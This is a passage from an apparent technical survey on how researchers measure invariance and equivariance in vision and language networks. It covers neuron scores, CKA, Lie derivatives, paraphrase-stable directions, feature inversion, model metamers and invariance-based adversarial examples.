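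Removing both cues would reveal this network's reliance on them, but the experimenter would have to suspect both to try it. With ten possible cues, there are 1,024 combinations to test. Even testing every possible image would not show which representation the network forms, since networks with different inner activity can give the same answers.

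## Measurements of the activity inside networks

Researchers can find out which representation a network forms by recording its activity for an image and for a changed copy, then comparing the two. Choosing how to compare them is difficult. A unit that always outputs zero stays the same when the cow in an image turns, but it carries no information about the cow. A layer can also change every one of its numbers while keeping the same information in another form.

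### Firing rates, distances and fitted maps

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, tested single hidden units. They counted a unit as firing when its output passed a threshold, which they set separately for each unit so that it fired for about 1% of random inputs. They then took the inputs that excited the unit most, changed them slightly and recorded how often it still fired. The unit's score is

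S = L / G,

where L is its firing rate on the changed inputs and G its firing rate on random ones. A unit that fires for 40% of the changed inputs and 1% of random inputs scores 40, and the maximum at that threshold is 100. A unit that always fires has L = G = 1, so it scores only 1. Dividing by G therefore builds selectivity into the measure.

Some of the test images were striped patterns, which the researchers could shift or rotate by exact amounts. Others were frames from videos of natural scenes, with frames up to five earlier or later serving as the changed copies. The videos allowed tests of rotation in depth, which no simple operation on pixels can produce.

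These networks were small and learned without labels. Stacked autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, became only modestly more invariant with depth, while a convolutional network became substantially more invariant from one layer to the next. On the videos, the best single-layer autoencoder averaged 32.4, so its units kept firing in roughly a third of the neighbouring frames.

We can also score a whole layer at once. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann, in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, use

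σ = 1 − d(x, gx) / d̄(x),

where d(x, gx) is the mean squared difference between the layer's activity for an image and its changed copy, and d̄(x) is the average difference between that image and all the others. The score is 1 if the activity doesn't change, and 0 if the copy is as far away as a typical different image. Kvinge and colleagues divide by the distance between images for the same reason.

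Hernández-García and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network on small photographs with heavy augmentation, including changes in geometry, contrast and brightness. None of its layers was more invariant to these changes than the raw pixels. They then added a term to the training loss that rewarded similar activity for altered copies of the same image. Invariance now increased with depth, except in the last layer. The network's accuracy at recognizing objects hardly changed, rising from 91.5% to 92.2%.

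Both scores count any change in a layer's activity as a loss of invariance, even if the change follows a simple rule. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi took another approach in 2015, which Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, describe as fitting maps between features for known changes to the image. In the simplest case, we look for one matrix M that satisfies

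Φ(gx) ≈ MΦ(x)

for every image x. If M is the identity matrix, the layer is invariant. Suppose instead that one unit detects a cow's head on the left of the picture and another detects it on the right. Mirroring the photograph changes their activity from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the matrix that swaps the two numbers describes this change for every photograph. The layer is then equivariant. If no matrix predicts the activity for new images, the layer may be neither, or its activity may follow a rule that isn't linear.

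### Training with only some categories transformed

*Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* combines a neuron score with a training experiment to test whether a network needs invariance to recognize transformed images, which none of the scores above shows. If a layer responds in exactly the same way to a blurred face and the sharp original, the network will give the same answer for both. This should hold even for people whose faces were never blurred in training.

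The researchers trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on photographs of 388 people, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They included normal images of every category, but for some categories they used transformed images about half the time. They then tested each network on new transformed images, both from these categories and from the ones shown only in normal form. They repeated the experiment, increasing the number of categories with transformed training images. Perin and Deny's experiment with rotated digits was similar, but they withheld a pose from only one class.

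The study applied 12 transformations to images of faces, including blur, noise, greyscale, halving the width of the image ("thinning") and rotations by 90 and 180 degrees. ImageNet already contains objects in many colours and orientations, so the researchers transformed its images only with blur, two kinds of noise and a high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail. They made the blur and noise strong enough that a network trained only on normal images failed on most of the transformed ones.

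They measured invariance neuron by neuron in the layer before the output. If a neuron's activity is a for the original image and b for the transformed one, its score for that image is

h = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.2/1.4, or about 0.86. If b falls to 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.6/1.0 = 0.4, and if the neuron stops responding (b = 0), the score is 0. The score depends only on the ratio of a to b, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it.

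A neuron that hardly responds, with a = b = 0.01, gets a perfect score, although it probably contributes nothing to recognizing the image. The researchers therefore divided each neuron's activity by its maximum and averaged its score only over images where a or b exceeded a threshold of 0.1 for faces and 0.05 for ImageNet. To check the threshold, they set all activity below it to zero. This silenced 80 to 90% of the neurons for a typical image but reduced overall accuracy by less than 1%. Silencing the active neurons instead left accuracy very low. The same kind of check showed that Goodfellow and colleagues' threshold is too strict for this purpose, because activity outside each neuron's top 1% still accounted for a substantial part of the accuracy.

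When training included transformed images of only a few categories, the networks recognized new transformed images from those categories almost perfectly. But they failed on transformed images from the other categories, and their neurons showed almost no invariance. So a network can be robust to a transformation without an invariant representation.

The near-perfect accuracy is suspicious because it was higher than when every category appeared transformed, although a network that has seen more blurred faces should be better at recognizing them. The transformation had probably become a class cue. If only one of the 388 people appears blurred in training, blur alone identifies that person, and if ten do, it narrows the choice to ten. When the networks misclassified transformed images from the other categories, they mostly assigned them to the categories they had seen transformed, which supports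 this explanation. In Achille and Soatto's terms, blur was not a nuisance in this training set, because it carried information about the label.

As more categories were transformed, blur became a less useful cue, and both the neuron scores and accuracy on transformed images from the other categories rose. Once invariance was appreciable, it was nearly the same for categories the network had seen transformed and those it had not. Across the trained networks, invariance correlated with accuracy on the categories never seen transformed, but a network did not need it to be accurate on the categories it had seen transformed.

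Invariance increased about twice as much for local changes, such as blur, as for geometric ones. Rotation was the hardest case. Even when most people had appeared rotated in training, accuracy on the remaining people rose by only a few percentage points. Unlike blur, rotation changes how the parts of a face are arranged, and the researchers suggest that the networks they tested have trouble with relations between distant parts. Invariance to blur also spread more slowly among ImageNet's classes than among faces, perhaps because the classes don't share a layout as faces do.

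To see how networks work without invariance, the researchers removed the absolute value from their formula and calculated (b − a)/(a + b). This score is 1 for a neuron that responds only to transformed images and −1 for one that responds only to normal images. For rotation, the neurons were spread across the whole range, with some specialized in one orientation and many in between. The two-unit cow classifier is an extreme case of such specialization, since its grass and head detectors support the same answer for different images.

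Jensen's inequality and the other arguments for augmentation don't distinguish between these two ways of getting the right answer, and neither does ordinary test accuracy. The across-category test does, but it requires retraining the network many times, so it isn't practical for an existing large model.

### Layers that change by a rule

For an existing network, researchers can ask whether its layers change in a regular way when the input is transformed. Nate Gruver and colleagues introduced a measure in 2023 based on the Lie derivative, which describes the effect of a very small transformation. Let gₜ be a rotation by the angle t, and let g′ₜ be the change it should cause in the layer. We rotate the input, undo the expected change in the layer and measure how fast the result varies:

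Lf(x) = d/dt [(g′ₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0.

If the layer is exactly equivariant, the expression in brackets equals f(x) for every t, so the derivative is zero. For an invariant layer, g′ₜ is the identity. Rotating the point (x₁, x₂) doesn't change x₁² + x₂², so the Lie derivative of this function is zero everywhere. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the derivative is −x₂, which is −1 at (0, 1) but 0 at (1, 0), so a test has to cover many inputs.

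The method requires specifying g′ₜ, which may be unknown for a hidden layer. According to Schlesinger and colleagues, Gruver and colleagues assume in practice that features arranged like an image rotate as an image would and that other features stay the same. A layer that perfectly follows a different rule then appears to have a large error.

Schlesinger and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need the rule. If a layer is equivariant, we can always undo g′. The activity z for the original image therefore determines the activity z′ for the rotated one, and the reverse is also true. They measure this with normalized mutual information,

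NMI = 2I(z; z′) / (H(z) + H(z′)),

where the entropy H is the amount of information in a variable. The result is 1 when z and z′ determine each other, and anything lower rules out equivariance.

They tried this on two standard image filters, using all 65,536 possible images of four by four black or white pixels. The Sobel filter they chose measures how brightness changes from left to right. The Laplacian filter compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides. After simplifying the outputs so that there were only a few hundred distinct ones, they obtained these values:

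| Rotation | Sobel filter | Laplacian filter |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 0.195 | 1.000 |

The Laplacian treats all four directions alike, so its output rotates with the image. For the Sobel filter, a half turn exchanges left and right, so the output rotates and its sign reverses. This change is easy to undo, and the test detects it as equivariance even though the sign reversal isn't specified in advance. A quarter turn replaces left-to-right differences with up-and-down ones, which the original output doesn't contain.

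Mutual information stops being a useful measure of invariance when nearly every image has its own output. Schlesinger and colleagues showed this with unfiltered images. The images shared 16 bits of information, the maximum, with their rotated copies, but they shared just as much with randomly chosen partners, because any pairing of distinct images is one-to-one. Real layers have the same problem because they produce continuous numbers, which rarely repeat from one image to another.

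For real networks, the researchers use centred kernel alignment (CKA), an existing measure of how similar two representations are. They subtract a layer's average activity, then make a table of the inner products between its activity for every pair of images. They make the same table for the rotated copies and calculate the cosine between the two tables. If the layer's activity only rotates or reflects when the images rotate, the two tables are identical and CKA is 1.

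Suppose a layer has a single unit, which responds to three images with 1, 2 and 3. If the rotated images give 3, 2 and 1, CKA is 1, because the responses have only been reflected around their average. If the rotated images give 2, 3 and 1, CKA drops to 0.25, because the distances between responses have changed. But no information is lost, since 1 always becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1. Schlesinger and colleagues created a case like this by giving each distinct output of the Laplacian filter an arbitrary new label. Mutual information stayed at its maximum, while CKA fell towards the value for randomly paired images.

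A low CKA therefore doesn't prove that a layer has lost information or that it follows no rule. CKA can also be high without invariance, as in the example with 3, 2 and 1, where it was still 1 even though two of the three responses changed.

Schlesinger and colleagues report that CKA also does not detect the kind of distortion that subsampling causes. In one experiment, subsampling a layer's output raised a direct measure of equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217. Blurring before subsampling reduced the error to 0.153, which agrees with Zhang's argument for blurring.

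CKA still did better than the Lie-derivative measure in a comparison of four networks that process sets of points. A network with lower numbers appears more equivariant.

| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Built to be equivariant to rotation | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary network, trained on rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary network, trained without them | 0.64 | 0.042 |
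| Untrained network | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie-derivative error ranks the only exactly equivariant network last because it counts any change in the features as error, and this network's features rotate with the input. When a pair of features rotates at the same rate as the input, its rate of change equals its length, which gives a relative error of 1. The untrained network ranks first because its features are almost constant. It is over 700 times less sensitive to its input than the others, so it appears invariant for the same reason as a classifier that gives every input the same label.

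Schlesinger and colleagues then applied CKA to ordinary networks on six kinds of task, including image recognition and predicting how fluids flow. Training on rotated copies of the data made the last layer more consistent under rotation for most tasks. The exception was colouring grey photographs, possibly because that task depends more on texture than on position.

### Rotation in large vision encoders

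Large vision models usually contain an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers for other components to use. Qiu and colleagues measured how similar these lists are for a written character and its rotated copy, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists. They tested the encoders of CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as well as SigLIP, which also learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

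The similarity was high for rotations of up to about 30 degrees and fell for larger ones. It fell most for DINOv2 and least for SigLIP and the Qwen encoder. It declined fairly steadily for English letters, but for characters from rarer scripts it sometimes rose again as the angle grew.

A high cosine is weak evidence of invariance because all the images may share a large common component. The lists (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, although their second numbers have opposite signs. Black characters on a white background could easily share such a component. Comparing rotated copies with different characters, as the distance scores do, would help to rule this out.

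A further test by Qiu and colleagues shows that the encoders' features contain information about rotation. They trained a linear classifier to predict the angle of rotation from the features of the original and rotated characters together. On scripts it had not seen, the classifier chose the correct angle out of nine 78.3% of the time for SigLIP, about 83% for CLIP and Qwen, and 93.3% for DINOv2, whose features had also changed most. Guessing would give 11.1%. The features therefore can't be exactly invariant to rotation, since they would then be identical at every angle.

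Recording the viewing angle may help with some tasks. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) studied a task from psychology in which a person sees two pictures of an unfamiliar block figure from different sides and decides whether they show the same figure or mirror images. They argue that an encoder that discards pose would be at a disadvantage on this task.

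A representation that ignored rotation completely could still solve the task if it recorded whether a figure was left-handed or right-handed. But a single picture rarely shows handedness directly, and working it out generally requires knowing the figure's orientation. Training can also lead supervised image classifiers to treat a figure and its mirror image alike, because they are often trained on mirrored copies of photographs with the same label.

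Mason and colleagues tested CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a supervised vision transformer, each in three sizes. For every layer, they trained a small classifier on pairs of representations to tell rotated figures from mirrored ones. Each version of the task had 20,000 pairs of images showing block figures, strings of characters or pieces of fruit on a table.

The supervised transformers generally did worst. In most models, performance peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the last. In the hardest version, where the block figures could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 model showed any ability, and only around layer 18, so measuring the final layer alone would have missed it.

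The researchers also rotated one figure through 360 degrees and plotted the activity of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models along its two main directions of variation. The points showed no clear pattern in layer 3, but in layer 16 they formed a smooth loop that followed the angle of rotation, as we would expect from an equivariant layer. This resembles DiCarlo and Cox's account of the brain, in which recognition straightens out the variation in pose instead of deleting it.

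### Paraphrases in language models

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning. Paraphrases don't form a group as rotations do, so nobody can write down the transformation g′ that a layer should undergo. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) instead compares how paraphrases and changes of meaning shift a model's activity.

The dataset has 1,400 groups of sentences, each built around one sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?" Each group has 20 paraphrases, such as "Which language holds official status in France?", and 20 sentences that mean something else, ranging from a question about France's currency to one about the longest river in South America. The researchers used half of each group to find stable directions and the other half to test them, in nine language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters.

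For each sentence, they take a layer's activity z at the last token, which is the last word or piece of a word. They then subtract the activity for the starting sentence, which gives a difference Δz. Averaging the products of these differences over the paraphrases gives one covariance matrix, and averaging over the changes of meaning gives another:

Sₚ = average of ΔzΔzᵀ over paraphrases

Sₘ = average of ΔzΔzᵀ over changes of meaning.

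For a direction v of length 1, vᵀSₚv is the average squared distance that paraphrases move the activity along v. The aim is to find directions in which changes of meaning cause a lot of movement and paraphrases cause little. These are the solutions of the generalized eigenvalue problem

Sₘv = λSₚv

with the largest values of λ, where λ is the ratio of the two amounts of movement.

Suppose a layer has two units. Changes of meaning produce an average squared movement of 25 in the first and 16 in the second, while paraphrases produce 25 and 1. The second unit is the better indicator of meaning because its λ is 16/1 = 16, while the first unit's is 25/25 = 1. If we looked only at changes of meaning, we would choose the first unit, even though paraphrases move it just as much.

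Ten paraphrases can reveal movement in at most ten directions, and most of these models have about 4,000 dimensions. In all other directions the measured paraphrase movement is zero, which would make λ infinite or undefined, so Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to Sₚ. A direction can still get a high λ merely because the ten paraphrases happened not to vary along it, which is why the held-out sentences matter.

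The researchers plot λ for a single group of sentences in a Llama model, and its largest values generally increased with depth. After adjusting for this increase, they found the clearest separation between paraphrases and changes of meaning in the middle and late layers. The interventions, averaged over all 1,400 groups, also separated the two most clearly in those layers.

In these interventions, the researchers split a sentence's activity into a part along the stable directions and a remainder. They replaced one of the parts with the corresponding part from another sentence, the donor, and let the model continue. They then measured how much its probabilities for the next token changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The averages for Llama-3-8B were:

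| Part replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has a different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stable directions | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Remainder | 0.138 | 0.114 |

Replacing the stable part using a donor from a different group of sentences raised the divergence to about 0.99. The other eight models showed the same pattern. The stable directions therefore affect the output, and much more when the donor's meaning differs.

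Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the directions. They selected directions along which paraphrases barely differ, so swapping the activity along them between paraphrases changes it only a little, and a small change usually has a small effect. A stricter control would move the activity the same distance along the stable directions as along others.

Exchanging the remainder between paraphrases changed the output more than three times as much as exchanging the stable part did, which is a problem for a clean division between meaning and wording. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the remainder probably still contains some information about meaning. Some of the change may also come from the choice of output, since the best next word can depend on phrasing as well as meaning. For example, "What is the official language of France?" and "Identify the official language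 of France" call for the same fact, but their answers could reasonably begin with different words.

The method calculates the stable directions separately for each starting sentence, so the results don't show that a single part of the model represents meaning for all sentences. The sentences were also artificial, and the researchers leave longer texts and other languages to future work.

### Similar activity and used activity

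A network's answer can change even when a layer's activity stays almost the same. The lists (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but if the next layer uses only the second number, its input has changed sign.

Information can also be present without affecting the output. Qiu and colleagues asked the model Idefics2, which uses SigLIP as its encoder with fixed weights, whether one character was a rotated copy of another. Its answers were close to chance on most scripts, although a linear classifier could identify the angle of rotation from SigLIP's features 78.3% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers trained the classifier specifically to find the angle. But it shows why reading information from a network's features doesn't establish that later processing uses that information, a property Pohl and colleagues call functionality.

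Testing whether a network uses a representation requires changing the activity and watching the output, as Dasgupta and colleagues did with their exchanges. The across-category study also silenced neurons, but it grouped them by how active they were rather than by how invariant, so its evidence that invariance helps a network recognize new categories of transformed images is a correlation, although a strong one. A more direct test would silence only the invariant neurons, then only an equally active set of specialized ones, and compare how well the network each time recognized blurred faces of people it had never seen blurred.

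## Images that a network cannot tell apart

A test that starts from a chosen change, such as a rotation or a paraphrase, can only show how a network responds to changes that somebody thought of. Researchers can also work backwards from the network's response to an image, searching for other images that produce the same response.

Suppose a unit adds the values of two pixels. It responds to the image (1, 3) with 4, and a search for other images that produce the same response would return (2, 2) and (4, 0). The search would show that the unit ignores how brightness is divided between the pixels, without anyone having to guess this beforehand.

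Vision scientists call physically different stimuli metamers if a system can't distinguish them. As *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) explains, lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to people because human colour vision relies on only three types of sensor. If each layer of a network takes input only from the layer before, images that match exactly at one layer also match at every later one, so the set of metamers can't shrink with depth.

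### Reconstructing an image from its representation

Feature inversion starts by recording the activity A that a photograph produces at a chosen layer. A second image, often random noise, produces the activity A′. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, measure the mismatch as

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

The algorithm then changes the second image's pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this thousands of times without changing the network's weights.

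The search returns only one of the many images that fit the layer's representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi added two penalties to the search, one on differences between neighbouring pixels and one on extreme pixel values. These make the image look more like a photograph, but its smoothness comes from the first penalty and is not evidence about the layer.

An alternative is to train a decoder, a separate network that turns representations back into images. If a representation fits a cow facing left and a cow facing right equally well, a decoder trained to minimize squared pixel error will return the average of the two images, which looks like neither.

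Decoders are still useful for comparing how much image information different encoders keep. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, found that encoders trained on image-based tasks keep much more of it than encoders trained on other tasks, such as matching images with captions. Similarly, the image generator in *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) produced pictures closer to the originals from the features of the image-trained DINOv2 than from those of CLIP.

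### Many images for one unit

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, applied the search to single units. The usual way to visualize a unit is to find the image that excites it most. They use two types of cell in the visual cortex to show what this misses. Simple cells respond to stripes of a certain orientation only when the light and dark bands are in the right positions (the right phase), while complex cells respond at any phase. The most exciting image for both types is a striped patch, so it doesn't distinguish them.

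Starting the search from different random images doesn't solve the problem. Cadena and colleagues simulated a complex cell that responded at more than 80% of its maximum to every phase but slightly preferred one. Four of six searches ended at that preferred phase.

They therefore optimized a batch of images together, maximizing

L = Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here yᵢ is the unit's response to image xᵢ, and P(xᵢ) is the image's probability under a model of natural images. The last term is the smallest distance between any two images in the batch, measured by the activity they produce in the preceding layer. The constants α and λ set the weight of each term.

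The average distance would be a poor substitute for the smallest one. If three of six striped patches share one phase and the other three share the opposite phase, pairs differ by 108 degrees on average, the same as for six evenly spaced phases. But the smallest difference is 0 degrees when patches share phases and 60 degrees when the phases are evenly spaced.

For each unit, the researchers used the largest λ that kept the average response above 90% of its maximum. In one layer of the image classifier VGG-19, this at least doubled the smallest distance, and for some units increased it a hundredfold. All 256 units in the layer were more invariant than units in a copy of the network with random weights, so training must have produced much of the invariance.

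Some units detected textures. One responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the lines' position or orientation. Convolution doesn't guarantee this, because a single unit at a fixed position can still be sensitive to phase. Other units detected shapes, such as a circular form in the lower half of the unit's field of view. They responded only when the shape was in the right place, but its colour and size could vary.

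Cadena and colleagues found almost no phase-invariant units in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, although it learned from the same photographs and reached comparable accuracy. Doing well at the task therefore doesn't determine which invariances the early layers learn.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of search to units that represent whole categories, such as "cup". The method searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one layer while changing the response of a later unit as little as possible. It generates images, keeps the best and varies them, so it needs only the network's responses, not its gradients.

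The kind of invariance found in ResNet-50 depended on the layer where the images had to differ. Requiring different pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Requiring different activity in a middle layer changed texture, and requiring it in a late layer changed pose. The invariance was approximate. In one test that required different pixels, the unit's response fell by an average of 34%.

### Sampling what a layer has discarded

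Rombach and colleagues generate varied images without running a new search for each one. Their method has three steps:

1. An autoencoder compresses an image into a code z̄ from which it can reconstruct the image. This code includes details that the layer under study may have lost.
2. A second network, t, takes the code z̄ and the layer's representation z and computes v, which describes what z leaves out. Training pushes v towards the same bell-shaped distribution whatever z is. Because t is invertible, z and v together determine z̄.
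3. To produce a new image, the researchers keep z, draw a random v, compute z̄ = t⁻¹(v | z) and decode it.

In the two-pixel example, z is the sum of the pixels and v could be their difference. The image (1, 3) has z = 4 and v = 2. Keeping z = 4 but sampling v = 0 gives the image (2, 2). The properties that stay the same across many samples are the ones the representation contains.

Sampling images avoids the averaging problem of ordinary decoders. For the output of the classifier AlexNet, the sampled images scored 27.4 on a standard measure of distance from real photographs, compared with 352.6 for an earlier decoder's images.

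Rombach and colleagues used the method on FaceNet, a face recognition network. They drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs, and the variation among samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. The pose of the face varied more in deeper layers, as it should in a network that identifies people, but glasses stayed in place at every layer. When they edited glasses in photographs, FaceNet's final representation changed considerably, so it may fail to recognize people who have just put on a pair.

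The method also illustrated texture bias. Samples generated from ResNet-50's representation of a patch of pure texture showed recognizable objects of the matching class, but those generated from its representation of a picture with altered textures showed nothing recognizable. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images relied on shape rather than texture.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, allow the same kind of comparison. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025) interprets features that vary between samples as information the representation lacks. This interpretation is valid only if the generator uses everything in the representation. If the generator does not use a detail, the samples will vary in that detail even though the representation contains it.

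### When the content changes and the output does not

A network can usefully ignore a cow's pose, but if it also ignores the difference between a cow and a horse, it fails at selectivity. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, searched for such failures. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as an image x* that gets the same response from the network as another image x, although a reliable judge, such as a person, would put the two in different classes. The better-known kind of adversarial example is an image with a tiny change that a person would ignore but that alters the network's answer.

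They built a classifier that loses no information. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers, and the conversion can be reversed. The first 1,000 numbers, zₛ, are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifier ignores the rest, zₙ. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%.

The researchers took zₛ from one photograph and zₙ from another, then ran the network backwards:

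x* = F⁻¹(zₛ, zₙ).

Each resulting image looked like the photograph that had supplied zₙ, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the other photograph. Almost any image content could therefore be paired with almost any set of scores. A gradient search on an ordinary ResNet-152, run to check whether the failure was peculiar to invertible networks, found it there too, though the scores were only approximately equal.

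Some invariance is unavoidable, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and 1,000 scores can't record them all. The fault is that the scores did not reflect the features people use to recognize the object. Testing a network with shifts, rotations and new backgrounds can show that it is too sensitive, but not that it is too invariant, because all of these changes preserve the object.

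Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The information that the image x carries about the label y divides into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ).

Cross-entropy increases only the first term, which allows the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues describe. In the farm example, zₛ could record only the ground and leave the animal's shape in zₙ. Exchanging zₙ would then replace the cow with a horse without changing the score for "cow". Consistent with this, a separate classifier trained on zₙ alone did even better than the original.

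Their remedy is to train such a second classifier alongside the network. It tries to read the label from zₙ, while the network learns to make this impossible, which forces the evidence about the label into zₛ. They tested it on handwritten digits with an added cue. In one version, the position of a single pixel gave away the digit during training and was absent in the test. In the other, each digit had its own background texture in training, and the test paired textures with digits at random. All the networks made almost no errors in training. Their test errors were:

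| Network and training loss | Pixel removed | Textures randomized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, with the second classifier | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The new loss helped, but an error rate of 60% means that the network still relied heavily on texture.

Large encoders have similar weaknesses. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) altered a photograph, with changes too small to notice, until its representation in CLIP nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph. An image can therefore have almost the same representation as one that looks entirely different to people, and a very different representation from one that looks identical. ImageBind, a model built on CLIP, put images with matching representations in the same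 class whatever they showed.

### Model metamers

Jacobsen and Salman and their colleagues looked for images with different content that a network cannot tell apart. Feather and colleagues instead started from random noise, adjusted it to match the network activity that a photograph produces at a chosen layer, and asked people what they saw. If the network ignored only what people ignore when they recognize objects, people should be able to name the object in every such image.

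The researchers used 400 photographs from 16 categories. They kept a metamer only if the network activity it produced matched the original's more closely than expected from a million random pairs of images, and if the network gave both the same label. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories. Guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time, and people classified the original photographs correctly at least about 89% of the time.

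The first experiments tested ten networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. People could usually recognize metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition declined with depth and came close to chance at the latest layers, where many metamers looked like noise. People's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Results were similar for two speech recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

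Feather and colleagues then changed the networks in several ways, including adversarial training, which repeatedly finds small alterations to the input that mislead the network and trains it to give the correct label anyway.

| Change to the network | Human recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Still approached chance at the last layers |
| Training on repainted images, to reduce texture bias | No improvement |
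| Training with random alterations of the same size | No benefit like that of adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late metamers remained harder to recognize than photographs |
| Filtering before subsampling | Large improvement at middle layers, little at the last |

Texture bias therefore can't be the whole explanation. Robustness itself doesn't seem to explain the benefit of adversarial training either. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to adversarial examples did not significantly predict how recognizable the metamers were (ρ = 0.31).

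Whether other networks recognized the metamers was a better predictor of whether people would. If recognizing objects required a network to ignore certain differences, other networks trained for the same task should ignore them too and give the metamer its original label. But both people and other networks mostly failed to recognize metamers made from the late layers of standard networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the invariance is idiosyncratic, meaning that it is specific to a particular network rather than required by the task.

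*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that adversarial training can make networks more vulnerable to changes in an image's content that leave the network's answer the same. This finding can hold alongside the favorable results for adversarial training. A network that learns to ignore every change below a certain size will also ignore a change that small when it turns one digit into another. Feather and colleagues start their search from noise and don't look for such cases.

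Passing the metamer test doesn't show that a network recognizes objects as people do. A network that just copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the original photograph. Feather and colleagues also suggest that the brain may not map many images onto one representation. It could keep identity and pose in separate directions, as DiCarlo and Cox propose, and still identify an object the same way in every pose.

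### Natural images and arbitrary ones

Earlier feature inversions had often produced recognizable pictures even from late layers. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, trace the disagreement to the way researchers generate the images. They minimized

‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(xₜ)‖ + λR(x),

where g is the network up to the chosen layer, xₜ is the target photograph and R is an optional extra term. They tried no extra term, one that favours natural-looking images, and one that favours images that look unlike the target.

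Their score is the share of generated images that look more like the target than like the noise the search started from. To test many networks, they used LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity.

| Network | No extra term | Natural-looking | Unlike the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training on ImageNet | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training on ImageNet | 51% | 46% | 14% |
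| ResNet-18, adversarial training on small photographs | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| VGG-16, adversarial training on small photographs | 0% | 41% | 1% |

The last two networks seem completely different with no extra term, but much less different with the term that favors natural-looking images. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without an extra term, because the term for natural-looking images makes every network's metamers look better than the network itself warrants.

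The exact percentages should be treated with caution. In a survey using images made without an extra term, people matched 99.5% of the images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the target, but LPIPS matched only 54%. LPIPS ranked networks much as people did but underestimated the good ones. The near-zero scores in the last column are also partly a result of the method, because the search used LPIPS to make the images look different and the score used LPIPS to judge them.

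Removing the extra term creates another problem, since the search may end far from any image that a camera would produce. Suppose two pixels are equal in every photograph, and a network uses only the first. It works just as well on photographs, but an unrestricted search will reveal that it can't distinguish (1, 1) from (1, 7). A search restricted to natural images, like Rombach and colleagues' sampling, would not reveal this. An unrecognizable metamer proves that the network's invariances differ from a person's, but it doesn't show that the network uses the wrong evidence on ordinary photographs. The difference matters if someone deliberately constructs misleading images, or if the two pixels are no longer always equal in a new environment.

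Matching an image to several networks at once can reduce the arbitrariness, because the image must then be a metamer for each of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, and other networks recognized about 42% of the late-layer metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most previous experiments. Metamers matched to several adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognize them, so a natural appearance doesn't guarantee the right content. The study tested recognition by networks, not by people.

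Tausani and colleagues tested how well people could recognize the images. As the researchers required images to differ at deeper layers, those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 became harder to recognize and those from a standard one became easier, so the advantage of adversarial training shrank with depth.

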